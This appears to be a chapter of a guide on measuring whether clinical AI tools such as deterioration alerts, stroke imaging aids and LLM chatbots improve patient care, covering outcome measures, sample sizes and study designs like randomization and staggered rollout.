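Visible alerts also reduced the use of drugs that raise blood pressure, but they increased emergency "code blue" calls, new kidney replacement therapy (such as dialysis) and *Clostridioides difficile* infections, which affect the gut and often follow antibiotic use. These increases are hard to interpret. Staff may have called for help sooner, and some patients may have needed dialysis only because they survived, but the extra treatment may also have harmed some patients. A hospital that measured only deaths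 would not have known to investigate these increases.

The chain can also help a hospital find out why a tool has failed. IHI's *AI Monitoring*, an article from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicted readmission for heart failure. The model passed the usual accuracy test but was wrong about most of the patients it flagged, so the problem was in the recommendation. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, describes an older trial in which a hospital sent accurate alerts to the nurse manager, but ICU transfers and deaths did not change. To find out why, the hospital would need to know whether the nurse manager told the doctors and whether the doctors then acted differently.

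### Three worked chains

The table applies the chain to a deterioration alert, software that flags blocked brain arteries on scans, and software that suggests an antibiotic for a suspected bloodstream infection. The time limits are examples that a hospital should adapt.

| Link | Deterioration alert | Imaging aid for stroke | Antibiotic adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Share of high-risk patients whose alert reached a clinician's screen | Share of scans with a blocked artery that the software flagged | Share of eligible patients for whom a suggestion appeared before the first order |
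| Decision | Share of alerts after which someone requested an urgent review within 15 minutes | Share of flagged scans that a radiologist opened within 5 minutes | Share of first orders that differ from the doctor's provisional choice |
| Care delivered (process measure) | Share of high-risk patients whom a doctor or rapid response team saw within 30 minutes | Minutes from the scan to the start of clot removal | Share of patients who received an effective drug within 24 hours of the blood sample |
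| Outcome measure | Death within 30 days of first crossing the risk threshold | Disability 90 days after the stroke | Death within 30 days of the blood sample |
| Balancing measure | Overdue checks on other patients during the same shift | Time to report urgent scans that the software didn't flag that day | *C. difficile* infection within 90 days |

For the antibiotic adviser, a drug is "effective" if it works against the bacterium the laboratory later grows, whatever the software suggested. Other advisers would need different measures. For example, *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) presents models that recommend treatments for ward patients who are getting worse.

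The period for counting outcomes should be long enough to catch delayed harm but short enough to exclude most events unrelated to the tool. It should start when the patient first crosses the tool's threshold, whether or not staff could see an alert, so that patients from before and after launch are comparable. It should end after a fixed number of days, even if the patient has left the hospital. SCREEN counted only deaths in hospital, and a hospital could improve that figure by discharging dying patients sooner.

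The committee also needs an outcome that is clearly good or bad, which rules out transfer to intensive care. A transfer may mean that staff failed to prevent a patient's decline or that they noticed it in time. The CONCERN software estimates a patient's risk partly from how often nurses check on the patient (Columbia University, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*). *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the CONCERN trial, in which unplanned transfers increased while the risk of death fell. A committee that had chosen fewer transfers as its goal would have counted this result as a failure.

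Even the number of cardiac arrests can be a misleading outcome measure. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of DeepCARS, which uses four vital signs to predict cardiac arrest within 24 hours. The trial counts only arrests that require resuscitation. But one possible response to an alert is to recommend a do-not-resuscitate order, so the count could fall without anyone living longer. The order may be right for the patient, but it shouldn't count as a prevented arrest. The researchers are also recording deaths and do-not-resuscitate orders, so they can check for this when they report results, expected in 2027.

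### A framework for deciding how much to measure

Kirchhoff and colleagues propose matching the amount of measurement to the tool. Their Diagnostic AI Contribution Score rates a tool from 1 to 5 on each of four scales. The hospital scores the tool as its staff use it, so the same language model could score differently for triage and for writing notes. A score of 4 or 5 triggers further requirements.

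| Scale | What a score of 4 or 5 requires |
|---|---|
| Severity of the disease | Patient outcomes, safety measures, adjustment for how ill patients were, and a fallback plan |
| Involvement of the AI | Records of overrides, escalations, drift and versions, and criteria for withdrawing the tool |
| Complexity of the data | Checks on missing data and on who saw the output, before anyone interprets patient outcomes |
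| Complexity of the clinical question | Measures of steps along the way, such as tests that found nothing or time to a final diagnosis |

Like the rest of the framework, the score is untested. Two authors scored four illustrative tools and settled their differences by discussion, so we don't know whether other hospitals would agree on the scores. The cut-off of 4 is arbitrary, and with a cut-off of 3 all four tools would trigger every requirement. No one has compared the score with a simpler rule, such as measuring more when the disease is more severe. The score also comes from work on pricing and reimbursement, which had a different purpose.

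In Kirchhoff and colleagues' examples, a sepsis alert and an imaging triage tool trigger the same three sets of requirements, although the sepsis tool may overwhelm nurses with alerts and the triage tool may delay other patients' scans. The committee can therefore use the score as a guide to how much to measure, but it still has to write out the chain to find the right measures. Their more useful advice is to label each measure by how confidently a hospital could attribute a change to the tool. A change in time to action is easier to attribute because it closely follows the recommendation, while deaths, readmissions and total costs come much later and are affected by many other things.

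### Where outcome data come from

Digital Health Canada's *Clinical AI Evaluation Toolkit* lists how much data each measure requires and the main reasons it may be uncertain. A committee can compare its possible sources in a similar way.

| Source | Delay | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and complications | Days to months | Low for hospital deaths, higher for complications and later deaths | Sicker patients do worse with or without the tool, and staff find more complications when they look harder |
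| Readmission | Usually 30 days | Low | Misses other hospitals, and patients who died can't return |
| Blinded expert rating of decisions | Weeks | High | Experts see only what staff wrote down, and may share the tool's mistakes |
| Guideline adherence | Hours to days | Low if software can check it | May reward agreement with the tool |
| Patient reports | Days to months | Moderate | The sickest patients are least likely to answer |
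| Safety incidents | Hours to weeks | Low | Staff report only what they notice and feel safe reporting |

Readmission and incident counts can both rise when care improves. A tool that saves very ill patients leaves more people alive to be readmitted, and a hospital that encourages reporting will record more incidents. Incident reports are better for finding cases to investigate than for estimating how often harm occurs.

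Expert ratings are expensive but are available sooner than most patient outcomes. The experts must not know whether the clinician saw the tool's advice. Penda Health took this precaution when physicians rated its consultations. Someone may have to edit the notes to remove phrases that reveal the use of AI.

Guideline adherence is quick and inexpensive to measure, but it can be circular. Suppose a sepsis tool recommends a large volume of fluid because the guideline does, and the share of flagged patients who receive it rises from 60% to 90%. The increase mostly shows that staff followed the tool, and the extra fluid counts as an improvement even if some of the patients who received it had failing kidneys, like the woman in Henderson.

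The circularity is worse if the tool also decides who is eligible. If a model misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, as the Epic model did, adherence could still be perfect because the calculation would leave out the missed patients. To avoid this, clinicians who didn't build the tool should define who is eligible and which exceptions are acceptable. The committee should then check a sample of both adherent and non-adherent decisions against patient outcomes.

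### Why outcomes alone are too slow

Deaths matter more than treatment times, but most hospitals would wait far too long for them to show whether a tool helps. To detect a change in a proportion from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. The last column below is calculated for a hospital that has to fill both groups and whose tool covers 200 patients a month.

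| Change to detect | Patients per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality falls from 5.0% to 4.5% | About 28,400 | Nearly 24 years |
| A process measure rises from 40% to 50% | About 385 | 4 months |
| Mortality rises from 5.0% to 7.5% | About 1,470 | 15 months |

One reason to track deaths anyway is that a serious harm would appear much sooner than a modest benefit, as the third row shows. In the DeepCARS trial, an independent safety review follows if cardiac arrests rise by more than 50% compared with the same months of earlier years.

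All these numbers assume that each patient's result is independent of the others. Patients who share a ward or a clinician also share habits and staffing, so each additional patient provides less new information. To allow for this, the analyst multiplies $n$ by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients in each cluster and $\rho$, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. With 50 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.49. The mortality comparison then needs about 42,300 patients per group and the process comparison about 574. Shared habits may produce a higher correlation for process measures. At 0.05, the process comparison would need about 1,330 patients per group, which is still far fewer than the mortality comparison.

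Kim and colleagues designed the DeepCARS trial to detect a fall in cardiac arrests from 6.7% to 4.0% among flagged patients. The simple formula, which ignores clustering, gives about 2,200 flagged patients in total, but the trial needed 7,002 because it randomized only four hospitals, which switched to the tool in stages. The researchers expected about a tenth of patients to trigger an alert, so they planned to enrol roughly 72,700.

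Restricting the analysis to high-risk patients reduces the number of patients needed, because more of them have the outcome. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports on 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals. Mortality was 23.1% before the hospitals introduced an early-warning system and 18.6% afterwards. That is a 24% fall in the odds of death, but adjusting for patients' risk reduced it to 18%, so part of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients. An analysis of high-risk patients can't reveal harm to everyone else, so Kim and colleagues plan a separate analysis of patients who never triggered an alert.

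Even pooled trials may not show whether predictive models reduce deaths. Yin and colleagues combined six randomized trials of ward surveillance, with 13,716 observations. For systems that used predictive models, the odds ratio for death was 1.22, with a 95% credible interval from 0.61 to 2.31. The true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm, and the researchers had very low confidence in the estimate. A single hospital's death rate is unlikely to show the effect more clearly within a year.

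### When a process measure can stand in for an outcome

A process measure can replace an outcome measure only if there is evidence that changing the process changes the outcome. An association isn't enough. For example, patients who get antibiotics quickly may do better because their illness was easy to recognize. The evidence should come from similar patients and from studies that didn't depend on the AI tool, and the tool shouldn't have another important effect that the process measure misses.

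Time to clot removal is a good measure for a stroke tool because research that predates the software links earlier treatment to less disability. The number of lactate tests is a poor measure for a sepsis tool, since a test helps only if someone acts on the result.

Measures that seem closely linked to death can also be poor substitutes for mortality. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* cites the EPOCH trial, in which hospitals introduced an early-warning system for children. Critical deterioration events fell, but mortality didn't. Deaths among children in hospital are rare, so the trial may have missed a small reduction in mortality, but the fall in deterioration events doesn't prove that there was one.

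Where good evidence exists, the committee can use it to estimate the likely effect on patients:

$$\text{fall in mortality} = \text{rise in share treated} \times \text{fall in risk for each extra patient treated}$$

If the process measure rises from 40% to 50%, 10 more patients in every 100 get the treatment. To reduce overall mortality from 5.0% to 4.5%, the treatment would then have to save five of every 100 extra patients who receive it. If these patients start with the average 5% risk, it would have to prevent every death among them. A treatment that prevented one death in five would reduce overall mortality only to 4.9%, and detecting that would take about 739,000 patients per group. A hospital could therefore be unable to detect a useful tool's benefit in its own death rate.

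### Balancing measures

The committee should choose a balancing measure based on how the tool is meant to help. If a tool works by prompting more investigation, the obvious downside is extra tests and treatment. The committee should count these for all eligible patients, along with the complications they cause, and compare them with the benefit. For example, if an imaging aid leads doctors to perform 40 extra biopsies and find two extra cancers, that is 20 extra biopsies for each extra cancer found. The patient representative can help judge whether that is acceptable.

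When software moves flagged scans to the front of the reading queue, other patients wait longer. If a radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan and three flagged scans jump the queue, everyone they pass waits another 30 minutes. The delay matters most for a patient whose urgent condition the software missed, because that patient now waits behind false alarms. Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend measuring the effect on unflagged cases. The committee should report urgent unflagged cases separately, because an average over all scans would hide their delays.

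To measure workload, committees need to track the time staff spend on alerts as well as the number of alerts, because ten alerts that take six minutes each use an hour of a nurse's shift. Time saved can also be misleading, since a doctor who spends three minutes less typing may spend four minutes more checking the AI's draft. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* therefore advises hospitals to interpret the time an AI scribe saves together with the burden of reviewing its notes, the quality of the notes and the rate of safety errors.

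### Effects on different patient groups

Outcomes can improve on average while getting worse for one group of patients. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports that the developers of most early-warning scores in use had not tested them in important subgroups, so a hospital often can't rely on earlier research to rule this harm out.

The committee should calculate measures such as missed cases, false alarms, overrides and time to action separately for each patient group, because the remedy depends on which measures differ. If the tool misses a larger share of deteriorating patients among those who speak little English, the cause may be the model or less complete records. If it flags them equally well but staff take longer to reach them, the hospital may need more interpreters. Sensible ways to group patients include age, sex, ethnicity, language, disability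 and conditions that make the usual treatment risky, such as kidney failure.

Small groups take much longer to assess. If a group makes up 10% of patients, the hospital needs data on about 3,850 patients in each period to have 385 from that group. Showing that a tool helps one group more than another takes even more data. Even with two groups of equal size, detecting a 10-point difference between their improvements takes about four times as many patients as detecting a 10-point improvement overall. The committee should assess only a few groups and should not treat "no significant difference" as evidence of equal care. For small groups, it will often learn more from reviewing every serious missed case than from a statistical test.

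### Testing staff without the tool

Software sometimes fails, and the Polish colonoscopy study raised the possibility that staff lose some of their unaided skill while they use it. A hospital can check for both problems, but it has to start before launch, because it can't measure afterwards how well staff worked before they had the tool.

For image reading and diagnosis, clinicians can work through stored cases with known answers without the tool, first before launch and then every six months with a new set of similar difficulty. This puts no patient at risk. Stored cases can't test how well an endoscopist searches the bowel during a live examination, so a hospital may also want some live sessions without the software. It should think carefully before doing this if good trials have shown that the tool helps patients.

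The committee should pool clinicians' results, because one person's score will vary a lot by chance. Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one takes about 820 unaided examinations in each period. Trainees need a different comparison because they may never have worked without the tool. The hospital can compare them with earlier trainees at the same stage if it kept the earlier trainees' results.

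Planned maintenance gives the hospital a chance to test how staff respond without an alert. While the system is off, the hospital can measure how quickly staff reach deteriorating patients and compare this with their response time before the alert was introduced. If they are slower than before, they have come to depend on the alert, and the fallback plan isn't working. Outages are often short and at night, so the hospital should compare them with similar shifts and combine several before drawing a conclusion. It should also run a drill at least once a year in which staff on a ward screen patients by hand. During the drill, the tool keeps running in the background, and a nurse who isn't taking part watches its alerts.

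## Testing whether the AI caused the change

Good measures can show a committee that care changed after a tool went live. To attribute the change to the tool, the committee also has to estimate what would have happened over the same months without it. Many hospitals base that estimate on the months before launch, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

### A guideline that arrives with the tool

Suppose a hospital switches on a sepsis alert on its medical wards in March. In the same month, a new national guideline takes effect, under which doctors should give antibiotics within an hour of suspecting sepsis. The guideline also applies to the surgical wards, which don't have the alert. Each percentage in this invented example is based on 400 patients.

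| Wards | Antibiotics within an hour, before March | From March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (guideline and alert) | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Surgical (guideline only) | 41% | 52% | +11 points |

If the guideline had the same effect on both kinds of ward, it accounts for 11 points of the 15-point change on the medical wards, and the alert accounts for the other 4. An analyst who looked only at the medical wards would credit the alert with all 15. The 95% confidence interval for the alert's effect runs from about -6 to 14 points, so the alert may have had no effect.

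Before-and-after comparisons can mislead in other ways. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) lists several, including long-term trends, other projects running at the same time and regression to the mean. Regression to the mean matters when a hospital buys a tool after an unusually bad quarter, because the next quarter would probably have been better anyway. An alert can also change which patients the hospital counts. If it leads doctors to diagnose milder cases of sepsis, the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis will fall even if the alert prevents no deaths.

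### Mortality notifications at Duke, with and without a control group

Duke University Hospital has tested similar notifications both ways. A machine-learning model identifies patients at high risk of dying soon, and their physicians get an email and a page recommending advance care planning, a conversation about the treatment a patient would want. The before-and-after study, *Quality improvement study using a machine learning mortality risk prediction model*, found that the share of high-risk patients with a documented conversation rose from 6.0% in 2019 to 56.5% in the project's final months, after statistical adjustment. But the hospital had also introduced a template for the notes, offered training and involved other teams, and the COVID-19 pandemic had begun.

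*Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning* (Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) randomized 70 attending physicians, half of whom received the notifications. The physicians cared for 314 high-risk patients between September 2021 and December 2022.

| Who documented a conversation | With notifications | Without | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
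| The randomized physician | 34.7% | 19.6% | 2.04 (1.16 to 3.59) |
| Any clinician | 52.8% | 42.8% | 1.31 (0.81 to 2.13) |

The notifications led physicians to document more conversations themselves, but it is unclear from the trial whether more patients had a conversation. The increase was 15 points on the first measure and 10 on the second, so about a third of the extra notes may have replaced notes that a colleague would have written.

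The control group's 42.8% was far higher than the 6.0% in 2019, although these physicians received no notifications during the trial. Most of the earlier increase therefore probably came from something other than the notifications, such as the template or a general change in habits. This comparison is rough because the studies covered different years and patients. Some control physicians may also have picked up the habit from the earlier notifications, in which case the trial understates the effect of the whole programme.

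More documentation doesn't necessarily change the care that patients receive. Ma and colleagues also measured length of stay and discharge to hospice, but the benefit they claim is in documentation. A separate Duke study, *Machine Learning for Targeted ACP in Cancer Patients* (2024), found that many more patients had documented conversations after notifications began; when the notified physician was an oncologist, for example, the share rose from 0% to 76.3%. Length of stay, hospice referrals, intensive care admissions, readmissions and deaths did not differ before and after notifications began.

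### Five designs

The designs below are listed roughly from most to least convincing. The later ones are often easier to arrange because they can accommodate decisions managers have already made.

| Design | Main assumption | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomizing patients, clinicians or wards | The care of one group doesn't affect the care of the other | The hospital can safely hide the output for some patients |
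| Staggered rollout in random order | Apart from the tool, all wards change in the same way over time | Every ward will get the tool, but not at once |
| Comparison group in shadow mode | Without the tool, both groups would have changed by the same amount | Managers have already chosen who goes first |
| Patients just above and below the alert threshold | Nothing except the alert changes at the threshold | Everyone above the threshold must get the alert, and many patients score close to it |
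| Interrupted time series with a control series | Other events affected both series equally | The tool is already live and the hospital has good records from before |

### Randomizing patients, clinicians or wards

A hospital can build randomization into its electronic health record. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* (Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes how UCLA Health did this to test an alert about HbA1c, a diabetes blood test that doctors rarely need to repeat within 30 days. The alert didn't use AI, but the same steps would work for a tool that does.

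1. When a doctor starts to order the test, the software checks whether the patient is eligible.
2. It randomly assigns the patient to have the alert shown or hidden, while keeping the two groups similar in age and previous test results.
3. It shows the alert or silently records that it would have appeared.
4. It keeps the patient in the same group for the rest of the study.
5. An analyst compares the groups as assigned, including patients whose doctors overrode the alert.

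In three months, UCLA enrolled 333 patients. Doctors signed 18 orders for the 172 patients in the alert group (10%) and 104 for the 161 in the hidden group (65%). The alert removed the order unless the doctor chose to keep it, so the result combines the effect of the information with the effect of removing the order by default. Setting up the system and running this first trial took about 340 hours of staff time, and UCLA had to buy a software licence.

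Stanford ran a randomized pilot of SmartAlert, a machine-learning tool that predicts when a repeat blood test is likely to give a stable result. Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues (2025) report in *SmartAlert* on 9,270 admissions to eight acute care units in two hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. In the 52 hours after the alert, patients in the intervention group had an average of 1.54 complete blood counts, compared with 1.82 in the control group, a 15% reduction, or about 28 fewer tests for every 100 alerts.

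The pilot is good evidence that SmartAlert changed what doctors did. It found no adverse effect on the secondary safety outcomes, which is reassuring but less conclusive, because serious harm from one missing blood count would be rare and a pilot of this size might not detect it.

A hospital that copies this design needs to record when the alert would have appeared for control patients. Otherwise, an analyst might compare patients whose results the model expected to be stable with all other patients, who would probably need more tests anyway.

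A randomized trial measures the combined effect of everything that differed between the groups, which may include more than the AI. *Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention* describes a trial that combined predictions of death with performance reports, comparisons with colleagues and automatic text messages. That trial can show whether the combination worked, but not how much the predictions contributed. To measure their contribution, a hospital could give both groups the reports and messages but use the model to select patients in only one group.

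### Contamination between colleagues

Contamination occurs when the tool affects the care of patients in the control group. NYU Langone Health had this problem in its first randomized project, which compared two versions of a flu vaccination alert. The software randomized patients, but virtually every nurse cared for patients in both groups and saw both versions. The project found no difference in how often nurses accepted the two versions. For its next alert, on smoking, NYU randomized whole medical practices.

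The UCLA team knew that clinicians who saw the alert for some patients might also change how they treated patients in the control group. The team still randomized patients because it expected few doctors to see the alert repeatedly. Of the 249 clinicians involved, 25 had patients in both groups. This contamination would be much worse with a sepsis alert that the same nurses see on every shift.

If control patients receive a share $c$ of the tool's effect, then

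$$\text{measured effect} = (1-c) \times \text{true effect}$$

and the study needs $1/(1-c)^2$ times as many patients. If $c$ is 40%, a true improvement of 10 points looks like 6, and the study needs about 2.8 times as many patients. Randomizing wards also requires more patients, but in the earlier example with 50 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier was only 1.49. In that example, randomizing wards is more efficient once contamination exceeds about 18%.

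Contamination can make a tool look either less or more effective than it is. Sarkisian and colleagues say it would make their alert look less effective, which is right when doctors learn from an alert and apply the lesson to control patients. But if nurses leave control patients to answer alerts about others, the control patients may get worse care, and the difference between the groups will grow. Randomizing wards largely avoids this problem unless the wards share staff, such as a rapid response team.

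Randomizing wards or teams works poorly when there are very few of them. In *Assessment of a Targeted Electronic Health Record Intervention to Reduce Telemetry Duration* (2018), researchers divided 12 care teams into two groups with a similar mix of patients, then randomly chose which group would see an alert. Grouping the teams was a sensible way to balance the patients, but it left only one random choice. If one group happened to have more cautious doctors, the researchers couldn't easily separate the effect of the doctors' caution from the effect of the alert.

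Randomizing clinicians, as Duke did, is a reasonable compromise when one person clearly makes the decision. It works less well when several clinicians share a patient. In that case, the committee should measure the whole team's actions, as Ma and colleagues did.

### Staggered rollout

In a staggered rollout, also called a stepped-wedge trial, the committee puts the wards in random order and turns the tool on in a few at a time until every ward has it. The SCREEN trial introduced its sepsis alert this way.

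The analyst then compares wards with and without the tool in the same month. If a new guideline takes effect halfway through, it affects both groups, so its effect mostly cancels out. The analyst must adjust for the calendar month because most of the periods with the tool come later. Pooling all the periods with the tool and comparing them with all those without it would repeat the before-and-after mistake.

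This design fails if wards don't keep to the schedule, for example because a struggling ward asks to go last. Wards still waiting may also learn from those that have started. The trial can also take a long time. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, a staggered trial of automatic orders in 11 US hospitals, enrolled patients for more than two and a half years.

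The longer a study runs, the more likely it is to be disrupted by an event that affects the whole hospital. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that a study of machine-learning deterioration alerts there had to end early because of COVID-19. Before starting, the committee should also agree on what evidence of harm would stop the rollout, because a fixed schedule makes it tempting to continue despite such evidence.

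### A comparison group in shadow mode

A hospital that has already decided which wards will get a tool first can still learn something by running it silently on the others. For the first few months, the tool runs in shadow mode on all wards, with its output hidden from staff. The hospital then shows the output only on the chosen wards. An analyst compares how much the care of flagged patients changed after that point on each group of wards, including patients whose flags stayed hidden.

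Shadow mode makes the patients more comparable, because the same model selects them in both groups. Penda Health used hidden outputs in a similar way for its comparison group. But shadow mode can't make the wards comparable. If managers start with the most enthusiastic wards, those wards might have improved without the AI. The committee should check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate during the shadow-mode months, and choose the first wards at random if managers allow it.

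Paul Testa, NYU Langone's chief health informatics officer, told TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* that the hospital first runs each new tool in the background for months at a time. Physicians, informatics specialists and a team that runs rapid randomized tests study how it behaves. The hospital then shows live alerts to a subset of physicians. For a tool that suggests high-risk diagnoses in the emergency department, for example, a small group of physician leaders checks whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant.

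NYU's staged rollout is a good way to find faults before a tool reaches most patients. NYU can also measure the model's accuracy during the silent months, before staff responses can distort it. But the trial with physician leaders is not a fair test of the tool's influence, because they are probably more interested in the tool than their colleagues and know that they are evaluating it. NYU could estimate the tool's causal effect by adding a stage in which it randomly chooses which physicians see the alerts.

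Testa also said that physicians dismissed fewer alerts after NYU added the factors behind each recommendation to the first screen. This is plausible, but he describes only a before-and-after comparison. NYU's testing team could check it by showing the factors to a random half of physicians. In its first year, the team completed 10 randomized projects on a budget of less than $350,000. The team found that letters reminding patients about overdue preventive care made no difference, and that stopping them would save $25,000.

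### Patients on either side of the threshold

Many tools calculate a risk score and show an alert when it reaches a certain threshold. Patients just below the threshold are almost as ill as patients just above it, but only the second group gets an alert. A sudden jump in treatment at that point is therefore probably due to the alert. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design:

$$\text{effect at the threshold} = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid s]$$

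Here $s$ is the patient's score, $c$ is the threshold and $Y$ is the measure, such as treatment within an hour. The first term is the average of $Y$ just above the threshold and the second is the average just below. Suppose an alert appears at a score of 60. If 42% of patients just above 60 get antibiotics within an hour and 30% just below do, the alert increased early treatment by about 12 percentage points for patients near the threshold.

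To use this design, the hospital stores every score, including those that produce no alert. The analyst plots treatment against the score, fits a separate line on each side of the threshold and measures the gap between the lines at that point. The analyst also checks that age, existing illnesses and the number of patients don't jump there. If unusually many patients score 59, staff may be delaying or changing entries to avoid an alert.

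When scores update throughout the day, a patient at 59 at noon may reach 61 an hour later. The analyst should therefore use the score at one fixed moment, such as two hours after arrival, and include only patients who haven't yet had an alert. Some patients below the threshold will still get an alert later, which makes the measured effect smaller. The design also fails if another protocol starts at the same score, or if staff can see a score of 59 and treat it as a warning.

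The result applies only near the threshold. Staff may already know that a patient with a score of 95 is in danger, so the alert could have much less influence. But the result still helps the hospital decide whether to move the threshold, because patients just below it would be the next to get alerts if it were lowered.

### Interrupted time series with a control series

If a tool is already live for everyone, the committee may have to rely on past records. It needs regular figures from before and after launch, preferably monthly for at least a year on each side so that every season appears in both periods. It also needs a control series that the same outside events would affect but the tool would not. In the invented sepsis example, this is the surgical wards. The analyst subtracts the control figure from the tool's figure each month and fits

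$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 L_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0)L_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $Y_t$ is the difference between the two series in month $t$, $t_0$ is the launch month, and $L_t$ is 0 before launch and 1 afterwards. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the immediate jump at launch and $\beta_3$ is the change in the slope. In the sepsis example, the gap between medical and surgical wards went from -1 to +3 points. If neither series was already rising or falling, $\beta_2$ would be 4.

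Without the control series, the analyst would see a sharp jump in March and credit the alert with the guideline's effect. Even with the control series, the design fails if something else happens that month only on the wards using the tool, such as the arrival of extra nurses. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so an analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident in the result.

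A control group measured only once before launch and once after is weaker, because it can't show whether the groups were already diverging. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared changes in 537 patients, some of whose physicians received notifications like Duke's. Relative to matched controls, patients in the notification group became five times more likely to have a documented discussion of their goals. Matching can account for a trend across the hospital, but not for other changes that affected only one group.

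A committee can also use a time series when only one department has the tool and there are too few wards to randomize. Niès, Colombet and colleagues (2010) used one in *Effects of automated alerts on unnecessarily repeated serology tests* to evaluate reminders about earlier blood tests in a cardiovascular surgery department in Paris.

### When the study needs ethics review

The committee should ask the hospital's ethics board whether the test counts as research before randomizing anyone, because the line between improving care and doing research is unclear. If it asks later, the hospital could already have experimented on patients without the required approval.

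Randomization doesn't automatically make a project research. UCLA's board ruled that the HbA1c trial was not research on human subjects and needed no approval. NYU's board reached a similar decision about minimal-risk projects in which people involved in patients' care tested ways to increase the use of recommended practices and promptly applied what they learned. Finkelstein, Brickman and colleagues (2015) agree in *Oversight on the borderline* that oversight by local leaders may be enough for minor, minimal-risk changes to care.

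Horwitz and colleagues exclude projects that test whether a clinical intervention is itself safe or effective, which they say require a clinical trial. By that rule, testing a language model that suggests diagnoses would require a trial, but testing new wording for an established vaccination reminder would not. The committee should expect to need full review if hiding the AI's output could delay treatment for a serious illness, if nobody has shown that the tool is safe, or if the study requires new information from patients.

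Either group could be at risk. Hiding an alert is hard to justify if good trials have shown that it saves lives, but showing it may be the more dangerous choice if nobody has tested it. OC Academy's *Randomized QI Trials* (2026), which summarizes a new framework for these studies, recommends that an independent panel confirm there is real uncertainty about which option is better. It also calls for continuous safety monitoring so that the hospital can stop a study if one group is clearly doing worse.

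Randomization is easiest to defend when the hospital can't offer a service to everyone. At NYU, community health workers helped high-risk patients, but the programme reached only 7% of those eligible. By choosing patients at random, NYU helped the same number and could measure the programme's effect. A hospital whose response team can visit only some of the patients an AI tool flags could also choose at random, provided that the most urgent patients always get a visit.

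### When a study finds no difference

A study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, a hospital either sent alerts to its rapid response team or hid them. Among 571 patients, 17.8% of those whose alerts were sent and 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden moved to intensive care. If the groups were about equal in size, the result is compatible with a difference of roughly 6 percentage points in either direction. The committee should decide before a study begins how small an effect would still matter, and afterwards check whether the confidence interval rules out an effect of that size.

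A study that finds no difference in clinicians' notes is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The specialist then gets a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff or not use it. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used PreA on their own than for those who did not use it.

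To see whether PreA had changed the specialists' decisions, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to tell which notes came from consultations with PreA. They used 576 notes from those consultations and 300 from the control group, and kept a third of them for testing. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.57, with a P value of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of notes labelled "assisted" that really were) and recall (the share of assisted notes that the classifier found):

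$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An F1 score of 0.57 is no better than chance here. About 66% of the notes were assisted, so someone who labelled them by tossing a coin would have a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.50, which gives the same F1.

The result is reasonable evidence that PreA didn't change the notes in a large and consistent way, as it might have if specialists had pasted its reports into them. However, the researchers had displayed the reports on patients' phones to prevent copying. A specialist can also adopt a diagnosis without copying any text, so the result is not "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content", as Tao and colleagues claim.

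The classifier could easily have missed that kind of influence. PreA might have changed a heart diagnosis for one patient and a skin test for another, leaving no common pattern across the 24 specialties. The same specialists also saw patients from every group, so they may have applied what they learned from PreA's reports to patients who hadn't used it. Many notes were also incomplete, and about a quarter to a third lacked the relevant section when reviewers compared them with PreA's reports.

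The researchers also compared the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments and found no significant difference. But these counts can miss a change in a decision, because a specialist who switches from a wrong diagnosis to the right one still records one diagnosis. Of the 111 specialists who took part, 72 called PreA useful for clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature. They may have been mistaken, but their answers are hard to reconcile with PreA having no influence.

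Before using a classifier, a committee should test whether the classifier can detect influence that is known to be there. An analyst could take notes written without the tool, change the diagnosis to the tool's suggestion in 5%, 10% and 20% of them, and find the smallest of these shares that the classifier detects. If it misses the change even at 20%, a null result is very weak evidence that the tool had no influence.

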